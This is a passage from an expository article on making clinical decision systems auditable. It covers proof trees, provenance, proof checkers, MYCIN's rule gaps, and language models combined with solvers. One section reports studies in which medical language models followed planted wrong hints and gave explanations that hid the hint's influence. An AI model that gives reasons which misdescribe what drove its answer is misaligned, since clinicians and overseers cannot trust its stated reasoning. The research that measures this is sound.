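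Default negation makes chains harder to record, because there is no entry to cite for an absent fact. It also lets new information cancel a conclusion. Under the two original rules, adding facts can only add alerts, but with the "no later result" premise, a new result of 50 withdraws an existing alert.

Answer set programming is a widely used way to write rules of this kind. Its solvers return an answer set, a collection of statements that fits all the rules. However, *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) points out that an answer set does not show why any statement belongs to it. The output can therefore lack a proof chain even when the rules are readable.

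Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, solve this with s(CASP), a system that answers questions by backward chaining and returns the successful search as a justification tree. To handle default negation, s(CASP) generates a dual for each set of rules, which sets out when their conclusion fails. Suppose a drug is dangerous for patients who have had angioedema (sudden swelling under the skin) and also for patients who are pregnant:

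danger ← angioedema

danger ← pregnant

There is no danger only if both rules fail, so the dual is

not danger ← not angioedema, not pregnant.

The engine now has to check each listed ground for danger and find that none applies, and each check becomes a line in the tree.

They tried this on a program that recommends treatment for chronic heart failure and encodes about 80 pages of rules. For one patient, the program chose ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. The tree gives the reasons in English. The patient has stage C heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat), based on a measurement of 0.35. There is "no evidence that" the patient has a history of angioedema, or is pregnant or planning a pregnancy. The tree also includes the diuretics that go with ACE inhibitors and two alternatives that the program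 discarded as incompatible. A doctor who knows of an episode of angioedema missing from the record can see which line is wrong.

Recording all this added at most 15% to the query's running time, which was 0.34 seconds without a justification. Another tool, xclingo, took almost two minutes because it had to process 1,024 answer sets that differed only in treatments unrelated to the question. It also gave no reasons for the negative conditions.

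At s(CASP)'s medium level of detail, though, the on-screen tree hides most conditions that hold by default unless users switch on an option. Programmers can also replace the standard English with their own, which can change the meaning. In a toy example about a man named Bob, "there is no evidence that 'home' holds" becomes "Bob does not stay at home". If a hospital did the same with pregnancy, a correct step based on an empty field would read like a test result. MYCIN was less prone to this error because it assembled its English from templates for the 60 or so building blocks that made up its rules.

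The wording "it is assumed that" appears when two statements each hold only in the absence of the other. For example, Bob goes to the opera if he isn't at home, and stays at home if he isn't at the opera. The rules allow either, and s(CASP) has picked one to answer the question.

### Datalog provenance

An s(CASP) tree gives one set of reasons sufficient for its conclusion. In another of the paper's examples, the program rejects laser surgery for a short-sighted patient. Either of two reasons would be enough: the patient is short of money, or corrective lenses are an option. The tree shows only the first, so if the patient turns out to be rich, it doesn't show whether the rejection still stands.

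The same thing can happen with metformin. Suppose the rule base includes the label's contraindication for metabolic acidosis, and the patient has an eGFR of 27 and a recorded acidosis. An auditor discovers that the eGFR was measured from someone else's blood. The five-line derivation fails, but the alert was still right because it also follows from the acidosis by a second derivation.

Research on Datalog has a precise way to list all such grounds. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, define a proof tree as a tree with the conclusion at the root, facts from the database at the leaves, and a correct rule application at every point in between. The support of a proof tree is the set of facts at its leaves. The why-provenance of a conclusion is the collection of the supports of all its proof trees. Leaving the arithmetic aside, the metformin alert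 has two supports:

{takes metformin, eGFR 27} and {takes metformin, metabolic acidosis}

Both supports for the alert include the fact that the patient takes metformin, so if that fact is wrong, the alert is wrong too. Removing either of the other two facts leaves one support intact.

A support contains facts but no rules, so it is an incomplete record for an audit. An auditor who sees only "takes metformin, eGFR 27" learns little more than the shaded note would show, because the support leaves out the eGFR limit and the comparison with it. Unlike the shaded words, however, these facts are certain to be enough for the conclusion under the rules, and the auditor can ask for the proof tree that connects them to it.

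Engines usually collect this information during the run. According to *Datalog with First-Class Facts* (2024), a typical implementation tags each fact and rewrites the rules so that each conclusion carries the tags of the facts it came from. The engine then follows the tags back to the original data. This takes a lot of storage, because the engine keeps a history for every conclusion, even those nobody will question. The alternative is to compute the provenance of a single conclusion when somebody asks for it.

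Listing every support can be impractical. If a rule requires any two low results, a patient with 20 of them has 190 pairs, each a valid explanation. When rules refer back to their own conclusions, there can be infinitely many proof trees, including some in which a statement helps to prove itself. These trees satisfy the definition but make poor explanations, so researchers have defined a narrower class, unambiguous proof trees, in which each fact has only one derivation. Not applying RULE112 served a similar purpose in MYCIN.

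Calautti and colleagues therefore propose showing a few explanations that differ as much as possible. They measure the difference between two explanations by counting the facts that appear in only one of the two supports, which gives 2 for the metformin pair, and look for the group with the largest total difference. Finding the best group is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases, even for a fixed program with a single rule. In their experiments, exact methods were practical for up to three explanations. An approximate method, which guarantees at least half of the best possible total, usually came close to the best and took less than a second in the vast majority of runs. An auditor would probably find three very different grounds for an alert more useful than 190 similar ones.

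### Languages for clinical guidelines

Hospitals rarely write their rules in Datalog. Two languages designed for medicine are Arden Syntax and PROforma.

Arden Syntax, a standard maintained by Health Level Seven, packages each decision as a medical logic module. A metformin module would have four working parts. The evoke part sets when it runs, for example whenever the laboratory stores a new eGFR. The data part reads the eGFR and the medication list, the logic part compares the eGFR with 30, and the action part sends the alert. Other fields hold the author, version, date and literature references, which an auditor needs to trace the rule's origin. The instructions for reading the local database differ between hospitals, so the same module can use different data in different places. The module contains only the rule, so to have a record of a particular alert, the hospital must also log the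 values that the module read and the version that ran.

PROforma, developed at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, describes a guideline as a network of tasks. An enquiry obtains missing information, a decision chooses between options, an action is something to carry out, and a plan groups other tasks and sets their order. Each option in a decision has arguments for and against it. This suits the patient with an eGFR of 34, for whom the label calls for a judgement about benefit and risk. The guideline could list good control of blood sugar as an argument for continuing metformin and the fall in kidney function as one against, and the doctor could see both.

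### Why the chain is faithful

The chain is a faithful explanation because the engine can produce the alert in line 5 only by applying Rule 2, and it can apply Rule 2 only once lines 1 and 4 are in place. If the engine logs each rule as it applies it, the log entries are the steps that produced the output. Anyone can also use the two rules to work out how a change in the input would affect the alert. For example, an eGFR of 34 stops it. In the worked example of attention, however, deleting the most heavily weighted word made the alert stronger.

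This argument holds only if the log comes from the run that produced the alert and nothing outside the rules creates or suppresses alerts. If a separate filter hides alerts that a doctor has dismissed before, the chain explains the engine's conclusion but not why the doctor saw no alert.

A proof tree computed later, as in on-demand provenance, may differ from the path the engine took. It still shows that the conclusion follows from the same facts and rules. But if a fault in the engine caused the alert, the later proof could hide that fault by giving a valid derivation of a conclusion the engine reached incorrectly.

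### What a proof checker guarantees

Tantow and colleagues note that fast Datalog engines rely on intricate optimisations and are rarely completely free of bugs. Researchers have built engines that are mathematically proven correct, but these can't yet handle as much data as optimised engines. Tantow and colleagues leave the fast engine as it is and check its individual results with a much simpler program.

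Their checker takes the rules, the facts and a proof tree, and goes through the tree node by node:

1. If a node has nothing below it, the checker looks it up among the facts, or among the rules that have no premises.
2. If a node has other nodes below it, the checker searches for a rule that leads from those nodes to this one, and for values of the variables that make the rule fit exactly.
3. If any node fails, the checker rejects the tree.

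For line 4 of the metformin derivation, Rule 1 fits if P is the patient and v is 27. If a faulty engine had used another patient's eGFR to derive this patient's contraindication, P would have to stand for both patients, so no rule would fit and the checker would reject the tree. The checker would not detect the error if the laboratory had put this patient's name on the other patient's sample, because the fact would then match the rule.

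Tantow and colleagues wrote the checker in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts all valid proof trees and no others. They also proved that a statement has a valid proof tree if and only if it is true whenever all the facts and rules are true. Together, these results guarantee that if the checker accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated facts and rules. This holds regardless of which engine produced the proof and whether a laboratory, a nurse or a language model supplied the facts.

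A proof stored as a tree can become very large because the tree repeats a shared step wherever it is used. If each level of a proof uses the level below it twice, 20 levels produce more than a million copies of the lowest step. The checker therefore also accepts proofs as graphs, which store each step once and let later steps refer to it. It must then check that the graph has no cycles, or two statements could each serve as the other's proof.

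The checker covers only plain Datalog, which has no arithmetic or negation. For the metformin alert, "27 is below 30" would have to be one of the facts, and something else would have to check it. A chain that includes "there is no later result" would need a different checker.

A valid proof of one alert also can't show that the engine found every alert it should have. The patient with an eGFR of 34 got no alert, so there is no proof tree to check. To confirm that no alert was warranted, an auditor has to check every rule that could have produced one and find the premise that fails in each, as MYCIN did for streptococcus and s(CASP) does with its dual rules.

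## What a proof chain leaves unproved

A derivation can pass a proof checker and still rest on a wrong fact or lack an important one. A rule may be mistaken or out of date, or the rule base may have no rule for the patient's situation. A derivation can also fail to show how uncertain its conclusion is, or be too long to read.

### A wrong fact

Suppose the patient stopped taking metformin in March, but nobody updated the medication list. Line 1 of the derivation, takes(patient, metformin), is now false. The engine still applies both rules correctly, and the doctor gets an alert to stop a drug the patient no longer takes. This mistake is easy to find, because line 1 gives the medication list as its source and the doctor can ask the patient.

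A wrong fact that suppresses an alert is harder to find. If someone types an eGFR of 27 as 72, the comparison 72 < 30 fails and no alert appears, so nobody has a reason to open the record.

Provenance, the recorded origin of a fact, helps only if someone checks the source. Following a link from line 2 to the laboratory's report would reveal the typing error, but not a mistake by the laboratory. The chain is equally vulnerable to errors made by a language model that extracts facts from notes.

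### A missing measurement

Now suppose nobody has measured the patient's eGFR. Rule 1 can't apply, so there is no alert, just as for a patient with healthy kidneys. The hospital could make this worse by adding a rule with default negation:

continue(P, D) ← takes(P, D), not contraindicated(P, D)

| eGFR on record | Does Rule 1 derive a contraindication? | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Yes | Stop metformin |
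| 90 | No, because 90 < 30 is false | Continue metformin |
| None | No, because there is no value to compare | Continue metformin |

In the last row, the system advises the patient to continue because it knows nothing about their kidneys. The hospital can fix this by requiring an eGFR result before the new rule applies, and by adding a rule that asks for the test:

request(P, eGFR) ← takes(P, metformin), not has_result(P, eGFR)

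Default negation does no harm here, because the rule is about what the record lacks.

MYCIN sometimes guessed when it lacked information. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* quotes a rule that assumes a round bacterium is gram-positive if the gram stain result is unknown. The rule's premise states openly that the result is unknown, but later rules treat the guess as an established fact.

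### An audit of 33,867 traces

In *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) tested what happens when a system confuses missing evidence with other kinds of evidence. They built an explanation engine for an existing program that compares patients with a knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts and the links between them. The engine turns the program's output into facts, applies rules to them, and recommends tests or care from a fixed list. The program compared each of 11,289 patients from public datasets on dengue, malaria and influenza with all three diseases, which gave 33,867 traces.

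For each feature of a disease, the engine keeps three properties apart:

- Availability is whether the patient's record has any value for the feature.
- Representation is how much of the information that makes up the feature is there, from none to all.
- Activation is how strongly the patient's value matches the disease, from 0 to 1.

Only unobserved evidence, such as a dengue test with no result, can lead the engine to recommend a confirmatory test. A white-cell count that doesn't fit dengue has an activation of 0 but still counts as observed.

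Das and colleagues then removed these distinctions from 90 traces from 30 patients, treating evidence as missing if it was unobserved, only partly recorded, or had an activation of 0. The disease scores and rules stayed the same, but the recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 traces. Ten patients' dengue traces lost a recommendation for urgent review, and ten other traces gained an unnecessary request for a test.

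The ten lost flags all involved haemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that the engine's rules treat as a warning sign in dengue. The rules recommend urgent review if a warning sign is observed with an activation of at least 0.5. If there is no such sign and less than 80% of the expected evidence is available, they recommend default care, such as rest and fluids. The haemoconcentration was only partly recorded, so the altered version labelled it missing, and the default rule applied instead of the urgent-review rule.

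When Das and colleagues replayed the rules on both sets of labels, they got the same recommendations the engine had given. Both versions therefore apply the rules correctly, and a checker that looked only at the steps would accept either. The experiment was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often real systems make this mistake. A milder change, which removed only the label for partly recorded evidence, altered all 90 reports but none of the recommendations.

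In the full dataset, the labels for availability and representation were consistent in 99.29% of 1,715,928 rows. The other 12,117 rows came from five combinations of feature and dataset, in which one table marked the evidence as observed and another marked it as missing. For those features, the labels conflicted for all or nearly all patients in the dataset, which the overall percentage doesn't show. The engine uses the table that marks the evidence as observed, so the conflict didn't affect its recommendations. A program that used the other table could mistake a measured value for a missing one.

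Das and colleagues also planted five kinds of fault in each of the 90 traces:

- an empty list of premises
- a false statement about the patient
- an unknown rule
- a source file that doesn't exist
- an action that isn't on the fixed list

The validator detected all 450 faults and accepted all 90 unaltered traces. It found the false statements by comparing each trace with a saved copy of the engine's output, so an error already present in the hospital's data would go undetected. It checked that each source file existed but not that the file supported the rule.

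The traces are less complete than the metformin derivation. Das and colleagues call them "partial execution records" because some steps list at most eight features and one omits the comparison it tested, as if the metformin chain left out "27 < 30". The traces also begin after the diagnosis, so none of their rules explain it. The underlying program assigns diagnoses by K-means clustering, which groups patients with similar scores, so a patient's diagnosis can depend on who else is in the dataset.

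The paper acknowledges that its checks do not establish that the rules express the intended medical knowledge or that the advice is clinically right. Two clinicians among the authors reviewed the recommendations, but not the rest of the system. A wrong "observed" label could suppress a test the patient needs, and finding such an error would require checking the source records.

### A rule that is wrong or out of date

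If someone wrote Rule 1 with > instead of <, a patient with an eGFR of 85 would get an alert with a valid five-line derivation. A doctor would notice the mistake at once, because the chain would show metformin as contraindicated on the grounds that 85 is above 30. A limit of 35 instead of 30 would look reasonable, and only someone who knew the label or looked it up would notice the error.

An outdated rule is even harder to spot because it was once correct. A hospital that missed the 2016 change to the metformin label would still apply the old limits on blood creatinine, and older doctors might remember them.

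### What Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules

To judge whether a rule is right, a reviewer needs to know why somebody wrote it. Clancey found that MYCIN recorded little about this when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. His teaching program, GUIDON, could show students which rule MYCIN had applied, but it couldn't justify the rule.

Clancey's main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without these causal steps, since they are the same for every child, so the rule omits them. A trace can therefore show that the patient is five and that the rule applied, but not that the rule is meant to protect the teeth.

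The reason matters when a doctor is deciding whether to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, discoloured teeth may be acceptable. A doctor who sees only the rule can't make that comparison, and might assume that the drug is dangerous.

The order of the premises also had a purpose that MYCIN didn't record. Its rule about alcoholism and meningitis has five:

1. The infection is meningitis.
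2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five premises hold, there is some evidence for two kinds of bacteria. The order of the premises makes no logical difference, but MYCIN worked through them from top to bottom, so the order determined which questions the doctor had to answer and when. The first three establish when the rule is relevant. The age limit rests on the assumption that children aren't alcoholics, and it prevents the question about alcoholism from coming up for them. Only the last premise is the evidence that the rule is about.

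A trace gives the five premises the same status, so a student could easily conclude that being over 17 is a risk factor for these infections. If a reviewer moved the age limit to the end, the rule would mean the same, but MYCIN would start asking about alcohol use even when the patient is a small child.

The order of MYCIN's questions was partly arbitrary from a medical standpoint. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended on when someone had entered it. It asked about alcoholism before steroids, for example, only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543.

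These gaps made the rules hard to maintain. According to Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), an earlier version of the chapter, people other than the original authors had difficulty modifying the rules. When Clancey rebuilt the rules for a new system, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with those authors to work out what their parts were for.

### Attaching reasons and sources

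The simplest remedy is to store a short justification with each rule, as Wallis and Shortliffe did in a prototype described in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981). They cite a MYCIN rule that recommends the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule doesn't mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against a dangerous bacterium, but a sentence of text could add this. They also describe a program by William Swartout that advises on doses of the heart drug digitalis. A second program wrote it from medical principles and recorded its design decisions, which the system could use to explain why a piece of code was there.

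NEOMYCIN separates the medical rules from the strategy for using them. One of its strategic rules is to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, and a separate classification lists which causes are unusual. A user can then see that MYCIN's questions about a weakened immune system belong to a search for unusual bacteria.

For Rule 1, a hospital could attach the relevant paragraph of the metformin label, the date someone last checked the rule against it, and the reason for the rule, which is the risk of lactic acidosis. A reviewer could then check the limit of 30 in a minute. Arden Syntax modules already have a field for the reference.

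The engine doesn't use the attached justification when it applies the rule, so the text is a kind of post-hoc explanation. If someone changes the rule's limit but doesn't update the text, the engine will still run, but the explanation will be wrong.

The right reason can also be hard to find. Clancey reports that doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave slow and tentative answers. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful. Any reason can also be questioned further. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to the chemistry of bone and then to the theory of chemical bonds, so the author has to decide where to stop.

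One might instead turn every causal step into a rule, so that the engine has to use the reasons. Clancey doubts this would work for diagnosis, because doctors can't observe many of the steps. They usually infer how bacteria entered the body from the diagnosis, not the other way round.

### A case that no rule covers

Suppose the medication list contains Janumet, a tablet that combines metformin with another diabetes drug. The engine still derives from Rule 1 that metformin is contraindicated, because the patient's eGFR is 27. But without a rule or fact that identifies metformin as an ingredient of Janumet, it can't derive that the patient takes metformin. Rule 2 therefore gives no alert, even though every statement in the record is true and both rules are correct.

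The hospital could have foreseen this gap, and one more line would close it. Clancey describes a case that was much harder to foresee. *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis, lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, and people normally caught it by going there. Then cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who hadn't travelled, because unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. An expert could work this out from how the disease spreads, but MYCIN could not, because its rules linked findings to diagnoses without representing transmission.

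A rule engine can report that no rule applied, which is more useful than returning nothing. But the report doesn't show whether the case needs no action or the people who wrote the rules never considered it.

### Uncertainty in a single number

An eGFR is an estimate, so patients with results of 29 and 31 may have equally poor kidney function. Only the result of 29 triggers the alert, and the derivation treats "29 < 30" as though the measurement were exact.

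MYCIN did try to represent uncertainty. Its certainty factors run from −1, for a statement known to be false, to +1, for one known to be true. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, their combined support is

a + b(1 − a).

The steroids rule assigns 0.4 to *E. coli* as the cause of meningitis, and the alcoholism rule assigns 0.2. For an alcoholic patient on steroids, the two rules combine to give 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. An auditor can verify the arithmetic but will have trouble saying what 0.52 means.

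One reason is that, as Clancey found, the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally reflect both how likely a diagnosis is and how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A rare but deadly infection could therefore get the same number as a common, mild one. An auditor who wants to compare a factor with hospital statistics would first have to separate the two judgements, which MYCIN didn't record separately.

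The total may also count the same reason twice. Steroids and alcoholism both weaken the body's defences, which is part of why each has a rule linking it to *E. coli*. The formula treats them as separate evidence, and the trace doesn't show the overlap because neither rule refers to the immune system.

A factor of 0, which Wallis and Shortliffe describe as indifference, is also ambiguous, because a statement can have a total of 0 either when there is no evidence or when the evidence for and against it cancels out. The metformin patient with no eGFR and one with two contradictory results would look the same. Das and colleagues avoid this confusion in their engine by storing coverage separately from activation, and they warn that neither number is the probability of a disease.

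### Checkable and readable proofs

Most clinical chains are short enough to read. For longer ones, Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype leaves out steps that are too simple or too detailed for the user. Someone who chose an expertise level of 3 out of 10 and asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones got two steps: the glands raise blood calcium, and the calcium causes stones. When asked for more detail, the prototype added the breakdown of bone and the rise of calcium in the urine. The summary is easier to follow, but an auditor needs the full chain because a mistake could be in a step that the summary skips.

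Some proofs are far too long for this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. In its first form it was 17 million lines of Lean, the language that Tantow and colleagues used for their Datalog checker. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

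1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Computers can do everything on this list except the first item. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A person who read one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to read it.

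Checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes how discoveries of bugs in Lean's core checker and its rivals spiked in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. This checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

The part left to people is much shorter. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026) goes through the roughly twenty lines that someone has to read to know what the code proves. A small omission in those lines can change what the code proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but the condition excluding zero is missing, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

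If a formal statement is false by mistake, it has no valid proof, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to catch, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, many with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could have assumed so.

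The metformin derivation has the same gap between the formal statement and its meaning. A doctor reads takes(patient, metformin) as "the patient takes metformin", but the system has established only that metformin is on the medication list. The checker processes only the symbols, so it can't detect which meaning the doctor has in mind.

A clinical system also leaves people with more to read than a mathematical proof does. Alpöge's proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians had examined long before. In a clinical system, every medical rule and every fact about the patient is a further assumption. The metformin alert has only two rules and two facts to read, but the heart-failure program built with s(CASP) could require reading up to 80 pages of guidelines.

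A reader who trusts the statement and the checkers can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding why. According to McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, no human has read all 17 million lines of the proof, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand. A rewritten version of about 76,000 lines appeared within a week, but it is still written for a machine and doesn't explain to people why the theorem is true.

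A proof can be useful to a hospital even if it is too long for anyone to read. For example, a checked proof could establish that the hospital's rules never recommend both starting and stopping the same drug for one patient. But a doctor deciding whether to override a metformin alert needs a proof short enough to show which fact or rule to question.

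## Systems that combine language models with formal logic

A language model can turn a clinic note into the facts that a rule engine needs. It can also write out reasons for its own answers, and these reasons often look like a proof chain.

### Written reasoning

Many language models produce step-by-step text, known as written reasoning or chain of thought, before or with their answer. For the metformin patient, a model might state that the eGFR is 27, that this is below the limit of 30, and that the patient should stop the drug. The rule engine's derivation has the same steps, but the engine can produce the alert only by applying its rules, while a language model can give an answer that doesn't follow from its text. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models in the journal *eLife*, describes a failure that clinicians found in the model DeepSeek-R1, in which the reasoning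 supported one option but the model chose another.

A careful reader can spot that mismatch, but reasoning that fits the answer without having influenced it is harder to detect. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, looked for such reasoning in 14 models, using four sets of medical questions, nearly all multiple-choice. In one test they changed a detail in the question, such as the patient's age or whether the patient had a fever, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. For example, when they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

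The averages for the 11 models whose reasoning they recorded were as follows (the 7.6% and 16.6% follow by subtraction):

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The unchanged answers were mostly acceptable, because for 98.5% of a sample of 197 edited questions, neither of two clinicians thought the right answer had clearly changed. The missing mentions are also weak evidence on their own, since a doctor might not bring up a patient's age if it made no difference.

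Two other tests avoid this problem. In the first, Xu and colleagues cut, reordered or altered the models' reasoning and had the models continue from the edited version. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of the 14 models. In the second, they asked nine models to answer without any reasoning, and the median model scored 0.4 points higher than with reasoning.

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that take images, warns that a model may follow whatever text it receives. Editing the chain could then change the answer even if the model's own reasoning normally has no effect. This would make reasoning seem more influential than it is, so it can't explain why Xu and colleagues found so little influence.

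They call such reasoning decorative, meaning it doesn't drive the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer, and their tests don't establish that. Decorative reasoning can still give a correct medical argument that helps a doctor check the answer.

The results may not apply to harder cases. These models were about as accurate on the questions without reasoning, so the reasoning text could add little. Most of the models were also small by 2026 standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

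*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

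The other quotations weren't necessarily irrelevant, since exam questions often include several findings that point to the same diagnosis.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that blacking out a quotation improved answers more often than it harmed them. But they calculated the rate of improvement only over questions that the model first got wrong, which were 8 out of 100 for ChatGPT-5. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points, which suggests that the deletions harmed more answers than they improved.

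Their clearest result comes from misleading hints. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. An explanation that gives only medical reasons for an answer the hint caused is unfaithful. In a hospital, a colleague's mistaken suggestion in the notes might have the same effect.

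These rates depend on how researchers detect a mention. Afolabi and colleagues searched for certain phrases and checked a sample by hand, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements. Researchers also disagree about what a missing mention shows. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the counterargument that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applies deletion tests to clinical decision support and concludes that accuracy, consistency and consensus are misleading signs of faithfulness. A hospital therefore can't infer from a model's correct or consistent answers that its reasons are genuine.

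All of these tests change some text and observe the output. Researchers could also compare the written reasoning with what happens inside the network, but the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that does this.

### From a clinic note to a derivation

One way to make the answer follow from the reasons is to have a program other than the language model derive it. The review *Critique of impure reason* proposes a framework in which a language model extracts diagnostic rules from clinical guidelines. A symbolic solver, a program that draws conclusions by logic, then applies the rules to the patient's data, determines the diagnosis and outputs the inference chain. The framework is theoretical, and the review doesn't test it.

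For the metformin patient, the language model would also have to extract facts from the note. The whole process would then look like this:

| Step | Performed by | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the note into facts | Language model | Whether each fact matches the note, by reading it |
| Turn the drug label into rules | Language model | Whether each rule matches the label, by reading it |
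| Derive the conclusion | Solver | That the conclusion follows from the facts and rules |
| Store the derivation | Ordinary software | Which facts, rules and versions the solver used |

Only the last two steps are traceable by construction. The record of the first two shows the language model's output but not how the model produced it.

Suppose the patient's eGFR is 34. According to the label, doctors should stop metformin below 30 and weigh its benefits and risks below 45. A language model that confuses the two limits could write this rule:

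contraindicated(P, metformin) ← eGFR(P, v), v < 45

The solver would correctly derive an alert to stop the drug, and a proof checker would accept the derivation.

A mistake in a rule can affect every patient, but the hospital can have an expert compare each rule with the label before anyone uses it. Facts are harder to control because every new note adds more of them. If the language model misses "stopped metformin in March because of nausea", someone has to reread the note to catch the omission. The hospital could make this check faster by requiring a quotation for every extracted fact. If the language model wrote new rules for each patient, the hospital would lose the advantage of checking them in advance.

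The review suggests showing clinicians the language model's attention weights and written reasoning together with the solver's inference chain. The inference chain deserves more trust because it shows how the conclusion follows, whereas the other two are uncertain evidence about how the language model extracted the rules. The review also suggests training another model to score the reasoning for coherence and fallacies. That might help find bad extractions, but a proof checker can already determine whether the solver's steps are valid.

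The review's simpler framework uses a language model to turn text into a table, then applies models based on decision trees, such as XGBoost. A person can follow one small tree, but XGBoost adds up the results of many trees and was the black box in the Johns Hopkins fall-risk study.

The solver design also makes some errors easier to fix. In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) think an auditable system needs three abilities, which are verification, traceability and correction. If the rule has the wrong limit, the hospital can change 45 to 30 and rerun past cases to find the patients the error affected. But if the language model keeps misunderstanding a phrase in the notes, the hospital may have to retrain it, which is expensive and can make it worse at other tasks.

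Guo and colleagues also describe shielding, in which symbolic rules override a network's proposed action if it is unsafe. The record can then show why the rules blocked an action, but not why the network proposed it.

### Database queries over measured cells

*Toward Auditable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in Pathology* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose visible reasoning steps are queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The system is given a small microscope image of tissue and must choose the correct description from several options, such as subtypes of cancer.

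1. A neural network, HoVer-Net, outlines the cell nuclei and classifies them by type.
2. Other software measures their shape, texture and position, estimates where larger structures such as glands are, and stores the results in a database.
3. Two agents based on the language model DeepSeek write queries, one about the whole image and one about details such as individual cells.
4. The database runs the queries.
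5. Another language-model agent compares the results with a reference range for each diagnosis, rates the fit from "excellent" to "poor", and turns the ratings into a confidence score.
6. A separate neural network, ResNet-34, classifies the image directly.
7. A final agent combines the two results and writes a report.

A simple query might be:

SELECT AVG(area) FROM nuclei WHERE type = 'neoplastic'

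This query calculates the average area of the nuclei that the first network classified as tumour cells. A pathologist can rerun it and get the same number, or object that variation in size matters more than the average. By contrast, a written explanation that mentions "enlarged nuclei" gives no measurement to check.

The steps around the query are less transparent. HoVer-Net might have misclassified the nuclei. The reference ranges for several core measurements come from the training images, but the language model supplies the others from its own knowledge. This is like the metformin system measuring the eGFR exactly and then comparing it with a limit recalled by a language model.

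Cao and colleagues tested the system on 2,275 images of colorectal cancer tissue in six classes and on GADVR, a more difficult set of 1,000 images in seven classes. They used 80% of each set for training and the rest for testing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| System | Colorectal images | GADVR |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given all measurements as text | 47.0 | 22.0 |
| Language model with SQL queries | 65.2 | 45.0 |
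| Image classifier alone | 94.2 | 78.0 |
| Full system | 96.5 | 83.5 |

Queries clearly helped the language model use the measurements. The full system also did better than the image classifier alone, but the GADVR test set had only 200 images, so the gain of 5.5 points is a difference of 11 images. The researchers split the data by image, so images from the same patient may have been in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

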